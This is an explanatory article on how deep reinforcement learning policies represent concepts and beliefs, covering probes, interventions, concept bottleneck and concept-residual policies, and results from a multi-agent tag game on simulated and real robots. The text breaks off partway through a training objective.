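# Concepts and beliefs inside deep reinforcement learning policies

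## What are concepts and beliefs in a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs to make sequences of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated building, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. It turns the agent's observations into an action through many simple arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, have no labels. A programmer who wrote a door-opening routine by hand would have a variable called "locked", but a trained network may compute an equivalent quantity, one that only resembles it, or neither.

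Researchers have tried two ways of connecting those numbers to concepts that people use, such as "the door is locked" or, in chess, "the king is safe". They either train the network from the start to compute the values of named concepts, or search a finished network's activations for those concepts. Both approaches use the everyday words "concept" and "belief" for technical objects, and the results are hard to judge without knowing which object the researchers meant.

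### A corridor with a key and a door

A simple example task has four cells in a row. A key lies in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 2, a locked door fills cell 3, and the goal is cell 4. The agent can move left or right, and it picks up the key by entering cell 1. Moving into the door opens it only if the agent has the key; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1, the only reward available, and ends the episode (one run of the task).

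Researchers use larger versions of this task, such as DoorKey, one of a set of grid worlds called MiniGrid. The agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal behind a wall (*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, 2026). In the variant in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent sees only a five-by-five square in front of it. Here too, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, with no reward for the key or the door.

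The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to its actions; here it is a neural network. Since most single steps pay nothing, comparing policies takes a measure that covers a whole run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of rewards from time $t$ onward, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

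$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

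Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the step and $s'$ is the next state. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent is in cell 2 without the key. If the door is locked, the shortest route is left, right, right, right. The reward arrives on the fourth move, so moving left has a Q-value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Moving right wastes a step against the door and leaves the same four-move route ahead, so its Q-value is $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$. If the door is unlocked, the agent can reach the goal by moving right twice, so moving right is worth 0.9, while the detour to the key is still worth 0.729. The best move is therefore left if the door is locked and right if it is unlocked. This makes "the door is locked" decision-relevant, because an agent without this information would confuse two states that call for different actions.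 Once the agent has the key, the lock no longer matters, because moving right is best either way.

The Q-values distinguish the two moves from cell 2 only when the discount factor is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, both moves have a value of 0 because neither gives an immediate reward. With $\gamma = 1$, both have a value of 1 because the agent can eventually reach the goal after either. Murphy shows the same two extremes in a simpler one-dimensional grid.

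The network initially behaves more or less arbitrarily. Q-learning methods repeatedly move the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters directly to raise the expected return. The designer doesn't specify which facts about the corridor the network should compute in either case.

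### What a concept is, and three claims about it

A concept, in the stricter usage, is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. The concept "locked" returns 1 when the door is locked and 0 otherwise, and "distance to the key" returns a number. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete concepts, which map input states, or parts of them, to a fixed set of classes. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, the concept "number of empty targets" maps each board to one, two, three or four. A concept's value may also depend on the future. One concept in the paper is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, which an observer can determine only after watching the episode to its end.

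If concepts are defined as functions, two concepts that agree on every situation anyone has examined look identical, even if people give them different names. Suppose every locked door in training is red and every unlocked door is green. "Locked" and "red" then take the same value throughout the training data, so the data cannot show which of the two a network computes.

When someone says that a policy "has the concept" of a locked door, then, they could be making any of three claims.

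The concept is *readable* if some simple function of the network's activations predicts whether the door is locked. The activations then contain this information, but the network may not use it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a representation can hold material that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

*The network uses the information.* If the information inside the network changed, the action would change in the matching way. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) illustrates why being able to read information from a network does not establish this. It trained agents to report, at every step, their beliefs about where four objects lay. The reports came from the same memory the policy used, but they were only a readout, so editing a report would not have changed the next action. The policy may well have used the same information by another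 path, but the reports did not show whether it did.

*The network's category is the same as ours.* The network draws the boundary where a person would, including in situations unlike the training ones. In the earlier example, locked doors were red and unlocked doors were green throughout training. If the network computes "red", an observer can use that variable to predict "locked" without error in training, and changing the variable will send the agent to fetch the key. The concept is readable and used, but it is "red" rather than "locked". Only a green locked door or a red unlocked one would expose the difference.

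### Beliefs under partial observability

So far the agent could see whether the door was locked. If it can't, the lock becomes a hidden state, a part of the environment's state that the agent cannot observe directly, and the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines a POMDP by its states, actions and observations, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and the probability $O(o \mid s)$ of observing $o$ in state $s$. The latest observation is no longer enough to act on. In Murphy's example, the same image of a door could come from many places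 in a maze, each of which may call for a different action. A good policy therefore has to use the history, meaning all past observations and actions.

The belief state condenses that history. It is the probability distribution over environment states given everything the agent has observed and done, $b(s) = p(s \mid \text{history})$. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

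$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of reaching $s'$, given the old belief and the action. The factor $O(o' \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the door is locked with probability 0.5, and a sign above it flashes "locked" or "unlocked" and is right 80% of the time in either case. Before the agent's first move the sign flashes "locked" twice, with independent errors. The lock does not change between flashes, so the carrying-forward step leaves the belief alone and only the observation counts:

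$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80, \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.80}{0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.20} \approx 0.941$$

The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each "locked" flash multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so two flashes raise them from 1 to 4 to 16, which is a probability of 16/17. An "unlocked" flash divides the odds by 4, cancelling one "locked" flash. This calculation assumes that the flashes are independent. If the second flash were a replay of the first, it would add no information and the belief should stay at 0.80.

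In the corridor, the agent's belief about whether the door is locked matters for choosing between fetching the key and trying the door. Fetching the key has a Q-value of 0.729 whether or not the door is locked. Trying the door has a Q-value of 0.9 if it is unlocked and 0.656 if it is locked, so its expected value depends on the belief.

| Evidence so far | Belief that the door is locked | Value of trying the door | Value of fetching the key | Best first move |
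|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.778 | 0.729 | right |
| one "locked" flash | 0.80 | 0.705 | 0.729 | left |
| two "locked" flashes | 0.941 | 0.670 | 0.729 | left |

The best move changes when the belief passes about 0.70. The first flash raises the belief to 0.80, so it changes what the agent should do. The second raises it to 0.941, which is more accurate but doesn't change the best move. Training only on reward therefore does little, in this corridor, to make the agent track the difference between 0.80 and 0.941.

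In any POMDP, the belief state is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally, meaning that the best achievable return depends on the history only through the belief, as Lambrechts and colleagues explain. The belief is hard to compute because the update requires the true transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent does not have, and because the number of states quickly becomes very large. Twenty doors, each locked or unlocked, already give more than a million combinations.

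A semantic belief variable is one named part of such a belief: a variable in the policy that designers train to hold the agent's estimate of a single meaningful fact. Ideally its value is the total probability of all states in which the concept $c$ takes the value $v$:

$$b_c(v) = \sum_{s:\, c(s)=v} b(s)$$

For the corridor, that means adding up every state with a locked door, wherever the agent stands and whatever it carries. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) use the same example, a binary variable for whether a door is locked, and propose training it against the door's true state. They extend the idea to second-order beliefs, one agent's estimates of what another agent believes.

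A handful of named variables is far smaller than the full belief state, but it leaves out how the variables depend on each other. Suppose exactly one of two doors is locked, with no clue as to which. The variables for the two doors are both 0.5, as they would be if each lock were set by an independent coin flip. Only in the first case does opening one door reveal the state of the other, and that difference can't be recovered from the two numbers.

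Some researchers use "belief" less strictly. Murphy applies "belief state" to whatever internal state the agent maintains from its observations, even a plain list of them. *Mimicking Human Intuition* (Gu, Qiao and Jiang, 2025) defines a belief as a probability distribution over actions, and its "concepts" are clusters of similar states that the algorithm forms. In the version for discrete actions, the belief attached to a cluster records how often the agent has chosen each action there, so a "belief" of 0.9 in "left" is a habit rather than a claim about the door that could be true or false.

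### Memory, probes and interventions

Most practical agents replace the exact belief update with a learned one. A recurrent network keeps a memory vector $h_t$, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation: $h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. Machine-learning papers often call this vector the "hidden state", which is easy to confuse with the hidden state of the environment. The Bayes update also computes a new summary from the old one, an action and an observation, and Lambrechts and colleagues give this parallel as their reason to look for beliefs in the memory. But the memory need not contain probabilities. In the corridor, a network could store $n$, the number of "locked" flashes minus the number of "unlocked" ones. The odds that the door is locked are then $4^n$,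 so $n$ fully determines the belief about the lock.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. They run the finished policy, record its activations along with the true value of the concept, fit the probe on part of the recordings and test it on the rest, without changing the policy. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are fitted weights and an offset, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. If $h$ contains the count $n$, a probe with weight $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ on that entry, zero offset and the logistic function $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ returns exactly 0.80 for $n=1$ and 0.941 for $n=2$. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network already represents, a worry that *A Survey on the Linear Representation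 Hypothesis* (2026) reviews. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second set of probes on the raw observation. If those do as well as the probes on the activations, the network has added nothing. A failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, since the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation or a concept value inside the network to test whether the agent's action depends on it. Suppose the corridor agent has seen two "unlocked" flashes, so $n=-2$ and it moves right. If researchers overwrite $n$ with $+2$ and the agent turns left for the key, its action depends on $n$. Changing $n$ from 1 to 2 would not test this, because both beliefs lie above 0.70 and even a policy that relied entirely on $n$ would act the same. Other interventions delete information. In amnesic probing, which *Decodability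 is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes, Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had identified and measured the effect on behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task. As a control, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes. Without this control, the effect of general damage to the network could be mistaken for an effect of removing the concept.

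An intervention should be complete, changing every copy of the targeted information, and selective, leaving everything else alone. If it overwrites one copy of $n$ while a second copy drives the action, the lock will seem to have no effect on the policy. If it also disturbs the agent's record of its own position, a change of action reveals little about locks. A null result may also reflect a badly fitted probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports experiments on a toy network and a language model in which probes fitted without any penalty on large weights predicted their target, but interventions along the directions they found failed the test of use. Sampling noise gives even an unused direction a slight correlation with the target, and a probe fitted without the penalty can pick up that direction.

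### Building concepts in, or finding them afterwards

When designers build concepts into a policy, they choose the names before training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a concept bottleneck as a function $g$ that maps the input to a vector of concept values, followed by a function $f$ that maps that vector to the output. Concept policy models place such a layer inside a policy, between observation and action. Designers then know which number is meant to represent "locked", and can check whether the concept is readable by comparing that number with the true value. This approach requires a list of concepts and their true values for training. If the list leaves out something the task needs, performance suffers. Oguntola and colleagues therefore pass extra unnamed information, called a residual, alongside the beliefs, but then have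 to discourage the policy from relying on the residual and ignoring the beliefs.

Researchers can look for concepts after training without changing the policy. This is the only option for a system that has already been trained, such as the chess program AlphaZero, which researchers have probed for human chess concepts. Probing still requires someone to guess the right concept and label examples of it. Even when a probe finds the concept, researchers need evidence from an intervention to show that the policy uses it.

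Neither a probe nor a concept layer guarantees that the network's category matches the human one. Either can pick up a different feature that coincides with the concept in the situations used to fit it. For example, if every locked door in training is red, a concept-layer variable named "locked" can score perfectly on its labels by detecting red.

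## How is a layer of named concepts built into a policy?

The design comes from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict a list of human-chosen concepts from an image, and then to predict the answer from that list alone. One network graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

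To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty for every difference between a unit and the concept's label. Once trained, the network estimates the concepts itself, without labels. If $g$ maps the image $x$ to concepts and $f$ maps concepts to the answer $y$, there are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and $g$ learns separately. In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

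$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model turns back into an ordinary network.

The models with a bottleneck were about as accurate as standard networks. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5%.

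It also let the researchers correct the model at run time by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and recomputing the answer. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because $f$ had been trained on true values, but they did slightly worse with no corrections. One joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when corrected. Its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so the true values differed from the inputs $f$ was trained on.

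### From a classifier to a policy

A policy outputs an action instead of a grade or a species. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes such policies for teams of agents, in which each agent chooses its action using only its own concept estimates. If two agents collide, an engineer can compare their estimates to see which agent's estimate of its teammate's position was wrong.

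In the corridor from the previous section, "locked" and "has the key" are together enough to choose the right move. With "locked" alone, the policy fails. The door is still locked after the agent picks up the key, so the concept layer's value doesn't change and the agent keeps moving left instead of heading for the door. The designer has to complete the list of concepts or pass the missing information to the rest of the policy some other way.

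Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried both, in what they call concept policy models. An encoder turns the agent's observation $z$ into a feature vector $x$. It includes a recurrent layer, so $x$ can also reflect earlier observations. The concept layer $c$ maps $x$ to $j$ numbers, the predicted concepts. An optional residual layer $r$ maps the same $x$ to $k$ further numbers with no assigned meaning. The action head receives both sets and outputs a probability for each action $u$:

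$$\pi(u \mid z) = \pi^{(2)}\big([\,c(x),\, r(x)\,]\big), \qquad x = \pi^{(1)}(z)$$

The plus sign in the paper's expression $c(x) + r(x)$ joins the two vectors end to end rather than adding them. In one of the paper's policies, nine concept numbers and 23 residual numbers make a vector of 32 numbers.

A concept policy is *hard* if it has no residual ($k=0$) and *soft* if it has one ($k>0$). The recurrent layer comes before the concept layer, so in a hard policy the agent's memory can affect its action only through the named concepts.

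Later work has kept this two-part structure. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses the hard form with yes-or-no concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layer but trains its units without labels, to help reconstruct what the agent observed, so the units can be named only after training.

### Training concepts and actions together

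Zabounidis and colleagues train the whole network at once. They start from a standard policy-gradient method for teams, multi-agent proximal policy optimization, and subtract a concept loss from the quantity it maximises:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u \mid z)\, \hat{A}\big] - \lambda \sum_i L^c_i(\theta)$$

The advantage $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that situation, so the first term makes better-than-average actions more likely. The second term penalises wrong concept values, with a weight $\lambda$ of 10 in the experiments. During training, the true concept values come from an oracle function, which is ordinary code with access to them.

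This is joint training in Koh's sense and has the same risk. Because the reward also adjusts the concept units, they can drift from their labels if $\lambda$ is too small.

For a continuous concept such as a distance, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a discrete concept it is the focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed for categories that rarely occur. If the network gives probability $p$ to the correct value, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. The focal loss, with the exponent that worked best for Lin and colleagues, is

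$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^2 \log p$$

Suppose an opponent is within range on one step in a hundred, and the network gives this a probability of 0.1 on every step. On the 99 steps when the opponent is out of range, the network gives the correct answer a probability of $p = 0.9$. The cross-entropy losses on those steps add up to 10.4, compared with 2.3 for the one step when it is in range. The focal loss reduces these to 0.10 and 1.87, so training concentrates on the rare case.

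The focal loss makes the concept layer harder to read as a set of beliefs. If a concept is true 80% of the time in situations the network cannot tell apart, the output that minimises this loss is about 0.63, not 0.80. The action head can adapt to that scale, but a person who reads the output as a probability will think the policy is less certain than the evidence warrants.

### Keeping the residual from copying the concepts

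Koh and colleagues had warned about side channels like the residual. If the residual holds a second copy of "locked", which is one form of leakage, correcting the named unit leaves that copy in place. The duplicated flash count in the previous section posed the same problem.

To prevent it, Zabounidis and colleagues whiten the joined vector. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every entry a mean of zero and a variance of one, and removes the correlations between entries. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, had used it in image networks, followed by a rotation that lined up each concept with its own axis. For an activation vector $a$ with mean $\mu$, the whitened vector is

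$$a' = D \Lambda^{-1/2} D^{T} (a - \mu)$$

where $D$ and $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The transformation stretches or squeezes the data along each eigenvector until the variance in that direction is one.

For example, if a concept unit $c$ and a residual unit $r$ each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.6, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Full whitening replaces $c$ with $1.19c - 0.40r$ and $r$ with $1.19r - 0.40c$. The new values are uncorrelated, but both units have changed, so the concept loss applies to the whitened values.

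In practice, Zabounidis and colleagues often had to limit the whitening to keep training stable, so they ran two steps of an approximation from *Iterative Normalization* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). In the two-unit example, the first step lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.42 and the second to 0.20. Larger layers need more steps, because the method first divides the covariance matrix by the total variance, and directions with a small share of that variance converge slowly. In a layer made of sixteen such pairs, two steps would lower the correlation only to 0.57. That figure is a rough guide because real activations vary less evenly, but two steps may leave much of the overlap in place.

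Even complete whitening removes only linear dependence. For example, suppose a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the residual contains its square. The concept and its square are uncorrelated, but the residual still reveals whether the concept is zero.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on image classifiers, measured how much this matters. The researchers replaced each image's predicted concepts with those of another randomly chosen image. A classifier that relies on its concepts should then do badly. On bird photographs, accuracy stayed at 0.75 with an unconstrained residual and at 0.60 with whitening, so the classifier still relied mostly on the residual. Accuracy fell to 0.19 when the researchers instead penalised mutual information, which measures dependence of any kind.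 Whitening did much better on knee x-rays, lowering accuracy from 0.67 to 0.38, about the same as a classifier with no residual.

### A game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their policies in a game between two equal teams. Attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. An agent can tag an opponent that is close enough and in front of it, which removes the opponent from play. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out.

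Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed scripts, chosen with equal probability: sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side, or act at random. Each defender observed the positions, velocities, orientations and tagged status of all agents as ready-made numbers. Its five concepts were:

- range: whether an opponent is within 0.8 map units and within 36 degrees of straight ahead
- strategy: which of the three scripts the attackers are following
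- target: which opponent to pursue
- orientation: the relative angle to each opponent
- position: the distance to each opponent

The hard policies learned all five concepts, while the soft ones learned only range, strategy and target and had to encode anything else in the residual. Because the two kinds of policy differ in both their concepts and their use of a residual, every comparison between them is harder to interpret. The baseline was a similar network with no concepts.

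The researchers trained two copies of each policy from different random starting points and ran each copy for 100 episodes in simulation. They then ran the two-against-two policies on small wheeled robots for 20 episodes, without further training. The "corrected" columns show win rates when an algorithm overwrote every wrong concept at every time step.

| Setting | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
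|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2v2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, 3v3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, 5v5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2v2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In simulation, the hard policies won clearly more often than the others at every team size. The soft policies' average of 0.51 is much less reliable because it comes from just two training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Some soft policies came close to the hard ones, and others did far worse.

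The concepts also influenced what the agents did. When the researchers fixed "strategy" at left or right, the defenders moved to that side. Forcing "range" to 1 made them attempt far more tags, and forcing both defenders onto the same target lowered their win rate. The policy therefore used these variables in the sense of the previous section, and its actions changed as the variables' names would suggest.

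### Correcting the concepts on real robots

On the real robots, the hard policy's lead disappeared. It won five of 20 episodes, against seven for the baseline, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The transfer could not hurt the baseline much, because its defenders drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the attackers did.

The hard policy did depend on the attackers, and its predictions about them were now badly wrong. The real robots moved and turned differently from the simulated ones, and tagged robots drove out of the play area instead of vanishing. The mean squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48, meaning the typical error grew from about 18 degrees to about 107. The policy predicted the wrong target 92% of the time, up from 20%.

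With every concept corrected, the same policy won 19 of 20 episodes. This is the only statistically significant gain from correction in the table. In a hard policy, the action head receives only the concepts, so correcting all of them removes all of the encoder's errors. The action head therefore still worked on real robots, and the failure lay in the step from observations to concepts.

Correcting every concept also bypasses the encoder, so 0.95 is the win rate of the action head when ordinary code supplies its inputs. A person watching the game could perhaps correct "strategy", but not the distance and angle to every opponent at every time step.

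The soft policy won two of 20 episodes without corrections and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that its residual carried errors from the change of setting, and nobody can overwrite a residual because its numbers have no known correct values. But the soft policy also had no position or orientation concepts to correct, which alone may explain the result. When the researchers corrected only range, strategy and target in the *hard* policy, it won 20% of its real-world episodes, no better than without corrections. The experiment can't show whether corrections would have helped a soft policy with all five concepts.

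### Which concepts mattered

The researchers also varied the list of concepts. In the table, the first column of results comes from hard policies trained with only the listed concepts. The other two columns come from the full hard policy with only the listed concepts corrected. All results are for two against two.

| Concepts | Trained on these only, simulation | Only these corrected, simulation | Only these corrected, real robots |
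|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| range, strategy, target | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| all except strategy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| position, orientation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without the position and orientation concepts, the win rate in simulation fell from 0.83 to 0.23, barely above the baseline's 0.19. With only those two, it was 0.80. The concepts that sound most like an explanation of the game, which plan the attackers are following and whom to chase, added almost nothing in simulation. They seem to have mattered more on the real robots, where correcting all five concepts beat correcting position and orientation alone, but only by three wins with 20 episodes per condition.

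Correcting more concepts did not always help. On the real robots, correcting every concept except strategy gave 0.60, worse than correcting only position and orientation. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this partly to worse strategy predictions when range and target were corrected, and partly to fewer collisions, since collisions had made the attackers easier to tag.

The ablation also gives the cleanest evidence about the residual. With range, strategy and target as concepts, a hard policy won 0.23 of its episodes and a soft policy won 0.51. The residual made up for some of what was missing, though unreliably. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from image classification. It tested three models that pass extra information alongside their concepts. The task involved robots, and the concept list left out the shape of their feet. Even when the listed concepts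 were perfectly corrected, none of the models beat an ordinary network. One had encoded the missing shape but made little use of it.

The hard policies' high win rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the task. They designed the five concepts by hand to contain enough information to play well. The observations were already clean features, which a motion-capture system supplied on the real robots. The two concepts that mattered most, distance and angle, can be computed with simple geometry from positions and orientations that the network already received. The concept loss taught the hard policies this geometry directly, while the baseline had to learn it from reward. The gap between 0.83 and 0.19 therefore reflects this extra teaching as well as the bottleneck.

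Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, without forcing its answer to depend on them. On the bird images its error rate was 16.2%, against 19.9% for the joint bottleneck model, and on the x-rays it did about as well. Learning the concepts can therefore help a network even when its answer doesn't have to depend on them, but overwriting those side predictions would not change the answer.

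## How can a policy be trained to state its beliefs?

The agent can calculate the distances and angles in the tag game from its observation, but it can't be sure of getting the right answer about a lock it can't see. The simulator holds that answer during training, and Oguntola and colleagues use it to train a concept layer that outputs beliefs about such facts.

### From a label to a probability

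The belief loss compares the agent's belief variables, $b$, with the true values, $b'$. It is mean squared error for continuous facts and cross-entropy for discrete ones. Each label for a lock is either "locked" or "unlocked", but the output becomes a probability because the same input appears with different labels in different runs.

Take 10,000 training runs of the corridor, with the door locked in half of them and a sign that is right 80% of the time. The sign flashes "locked" twice in about 3,200 of the locked runs and 200 of the unlocked ones. The network receives the same input in all 3,400 cases and has to give the same output. If $p$ is the share of those cases in which the door is locked and $q$ is the output, the average cross-entropy is

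$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $q = p$. Here $p = 3200/3400 \approx 0.941$, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gave earlier. Nobody gave the network Bayes' rule or the sign's error rate. In general, the output that minimises expected cross-entropy is the posterior probability of the fact given the network's input. The focal loss in the tag game was not minimised at the posterior.

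Unlike reward in the corridor, the belief loss depends on whether the belief is 0.80 or 0.941. After two flashes, the average loss is 0.30 for an output of 0.80 and 0.22 for an output of 0.941.

For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-c)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(c \mid x) + \big(q - \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]\big)^2$$

The network can't change the first part, so the best output is the posterior mean, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$. The mean is less informative than a full distribution. If a key is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 9, the posterior mean is cell 5, where the key never is. An agent certain that the key was in cell 5 would give the same output.

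These results describe the best possible output, which a real network only approximates. The best output also depends on the input the network receives. If the network has no memory of the first flash, its best output after the second is 0.80. Oguntola and colleagues describe the policy's input as a vector of current observations and mention no memory, so their agents' beliefs may have been based only on what they observed at that moment. The probabilities reflect how often things happened in training. If 90% of doors are locked after deployment, a network trained on an even split will underestimate the chance that a door is locked.

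### Separating the residual from the beliefs

Like the soft policies of the tag game, the policy also receives a residual, $z$. Instead of whitening, Oguntola and colleagues penalise mutual information, which is zero only if the beliefs and the residual are statistically independent:

$$I(B;Z) = D_{KL}\big(P_{BZ} \,\|\, P_B \otimes P_Z\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p(b,z)}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid b)}{p(z)}\right]$$

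Nobody can compute this directly, because the distributions of the network's activations have no known formula. The method therefore uses a bound that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2020. A second network, $q_\theta(z \mid b)$, learns to predict the residual from the beliefs by minimising

$$L_q(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{p(b,z)}\big[\log q_\theta(z \mid b)\big]$$

The policy then pays a penalty for residuals that this network can predict:

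$$L_{residual}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{p(b,z)}\big[\log q_\theta(z \mid b)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(b)}\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[\log q_\theta(z \mid b)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the policy's parameters. The first term scores residuals against the beliefs from the same situation. The second scores them against beliefs from unrelated situations. If knowing the right beliefs makes the residual easier to predict, the first term is larger.

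When $q_\theta$ equals the true conditional distribution, the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. The penalty minus the mutual information is the average over $z$ of $\log p(z) - \mathbb{E}_{p(b)}[\log p(z \mid b)]$. This is never negative, because $p(z)$ is the average of $p(z \mid b)$ over beliefs, and the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The bound can be loose. If a belief and a residual each take two values equally often and agree 90% of the time, their mutual information is 0.37 and the penalty is 0.88. The penalty and the mutual information are both zero when the belief and residual are independent.

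The guarantee fails if $q_\theta$ is badly trained. If $q_\theta$ ignores the beliefs and always makes the same prediction, the two terms cancel and the penalty is zero, however much the residual has copied. Training therefore alternates between $q_\theta$ and the policy, updating both on every batch.

The penalty compares the residual with the agent's belief rather than with the fact itself. This makes no difference if the belief is the exact posterior, because the belief then captures everything the input reveals about the lock, and a residual independent of it can't add anything. But if the belief is inaccurate, the residual can hold evidence that the belief variable missed, and the policy may act on a better estimate than the one it displays.

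The main evidence for how well the penalty works comes from image classifiers. Besides the bird and knee tests above, Zabounidis and colleagues tried it with incomplete or unreliable concepts. In one test, the concepts were 20 broad categories of image, and the residual had to distinguish between five classes within each category. When the researchers swapped in another image's concepts, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.08 with the penalty but only to 0.59 with whitening. On bird photographs with noisy concept labels, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.54 even with the penalty, so the classifier still relied mostly on the residual. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to five image datasets and reports that the penalty restored reliance on the concepts without a loss of accuracy.

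### The combined objective

The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximises

$$J_{PPO}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

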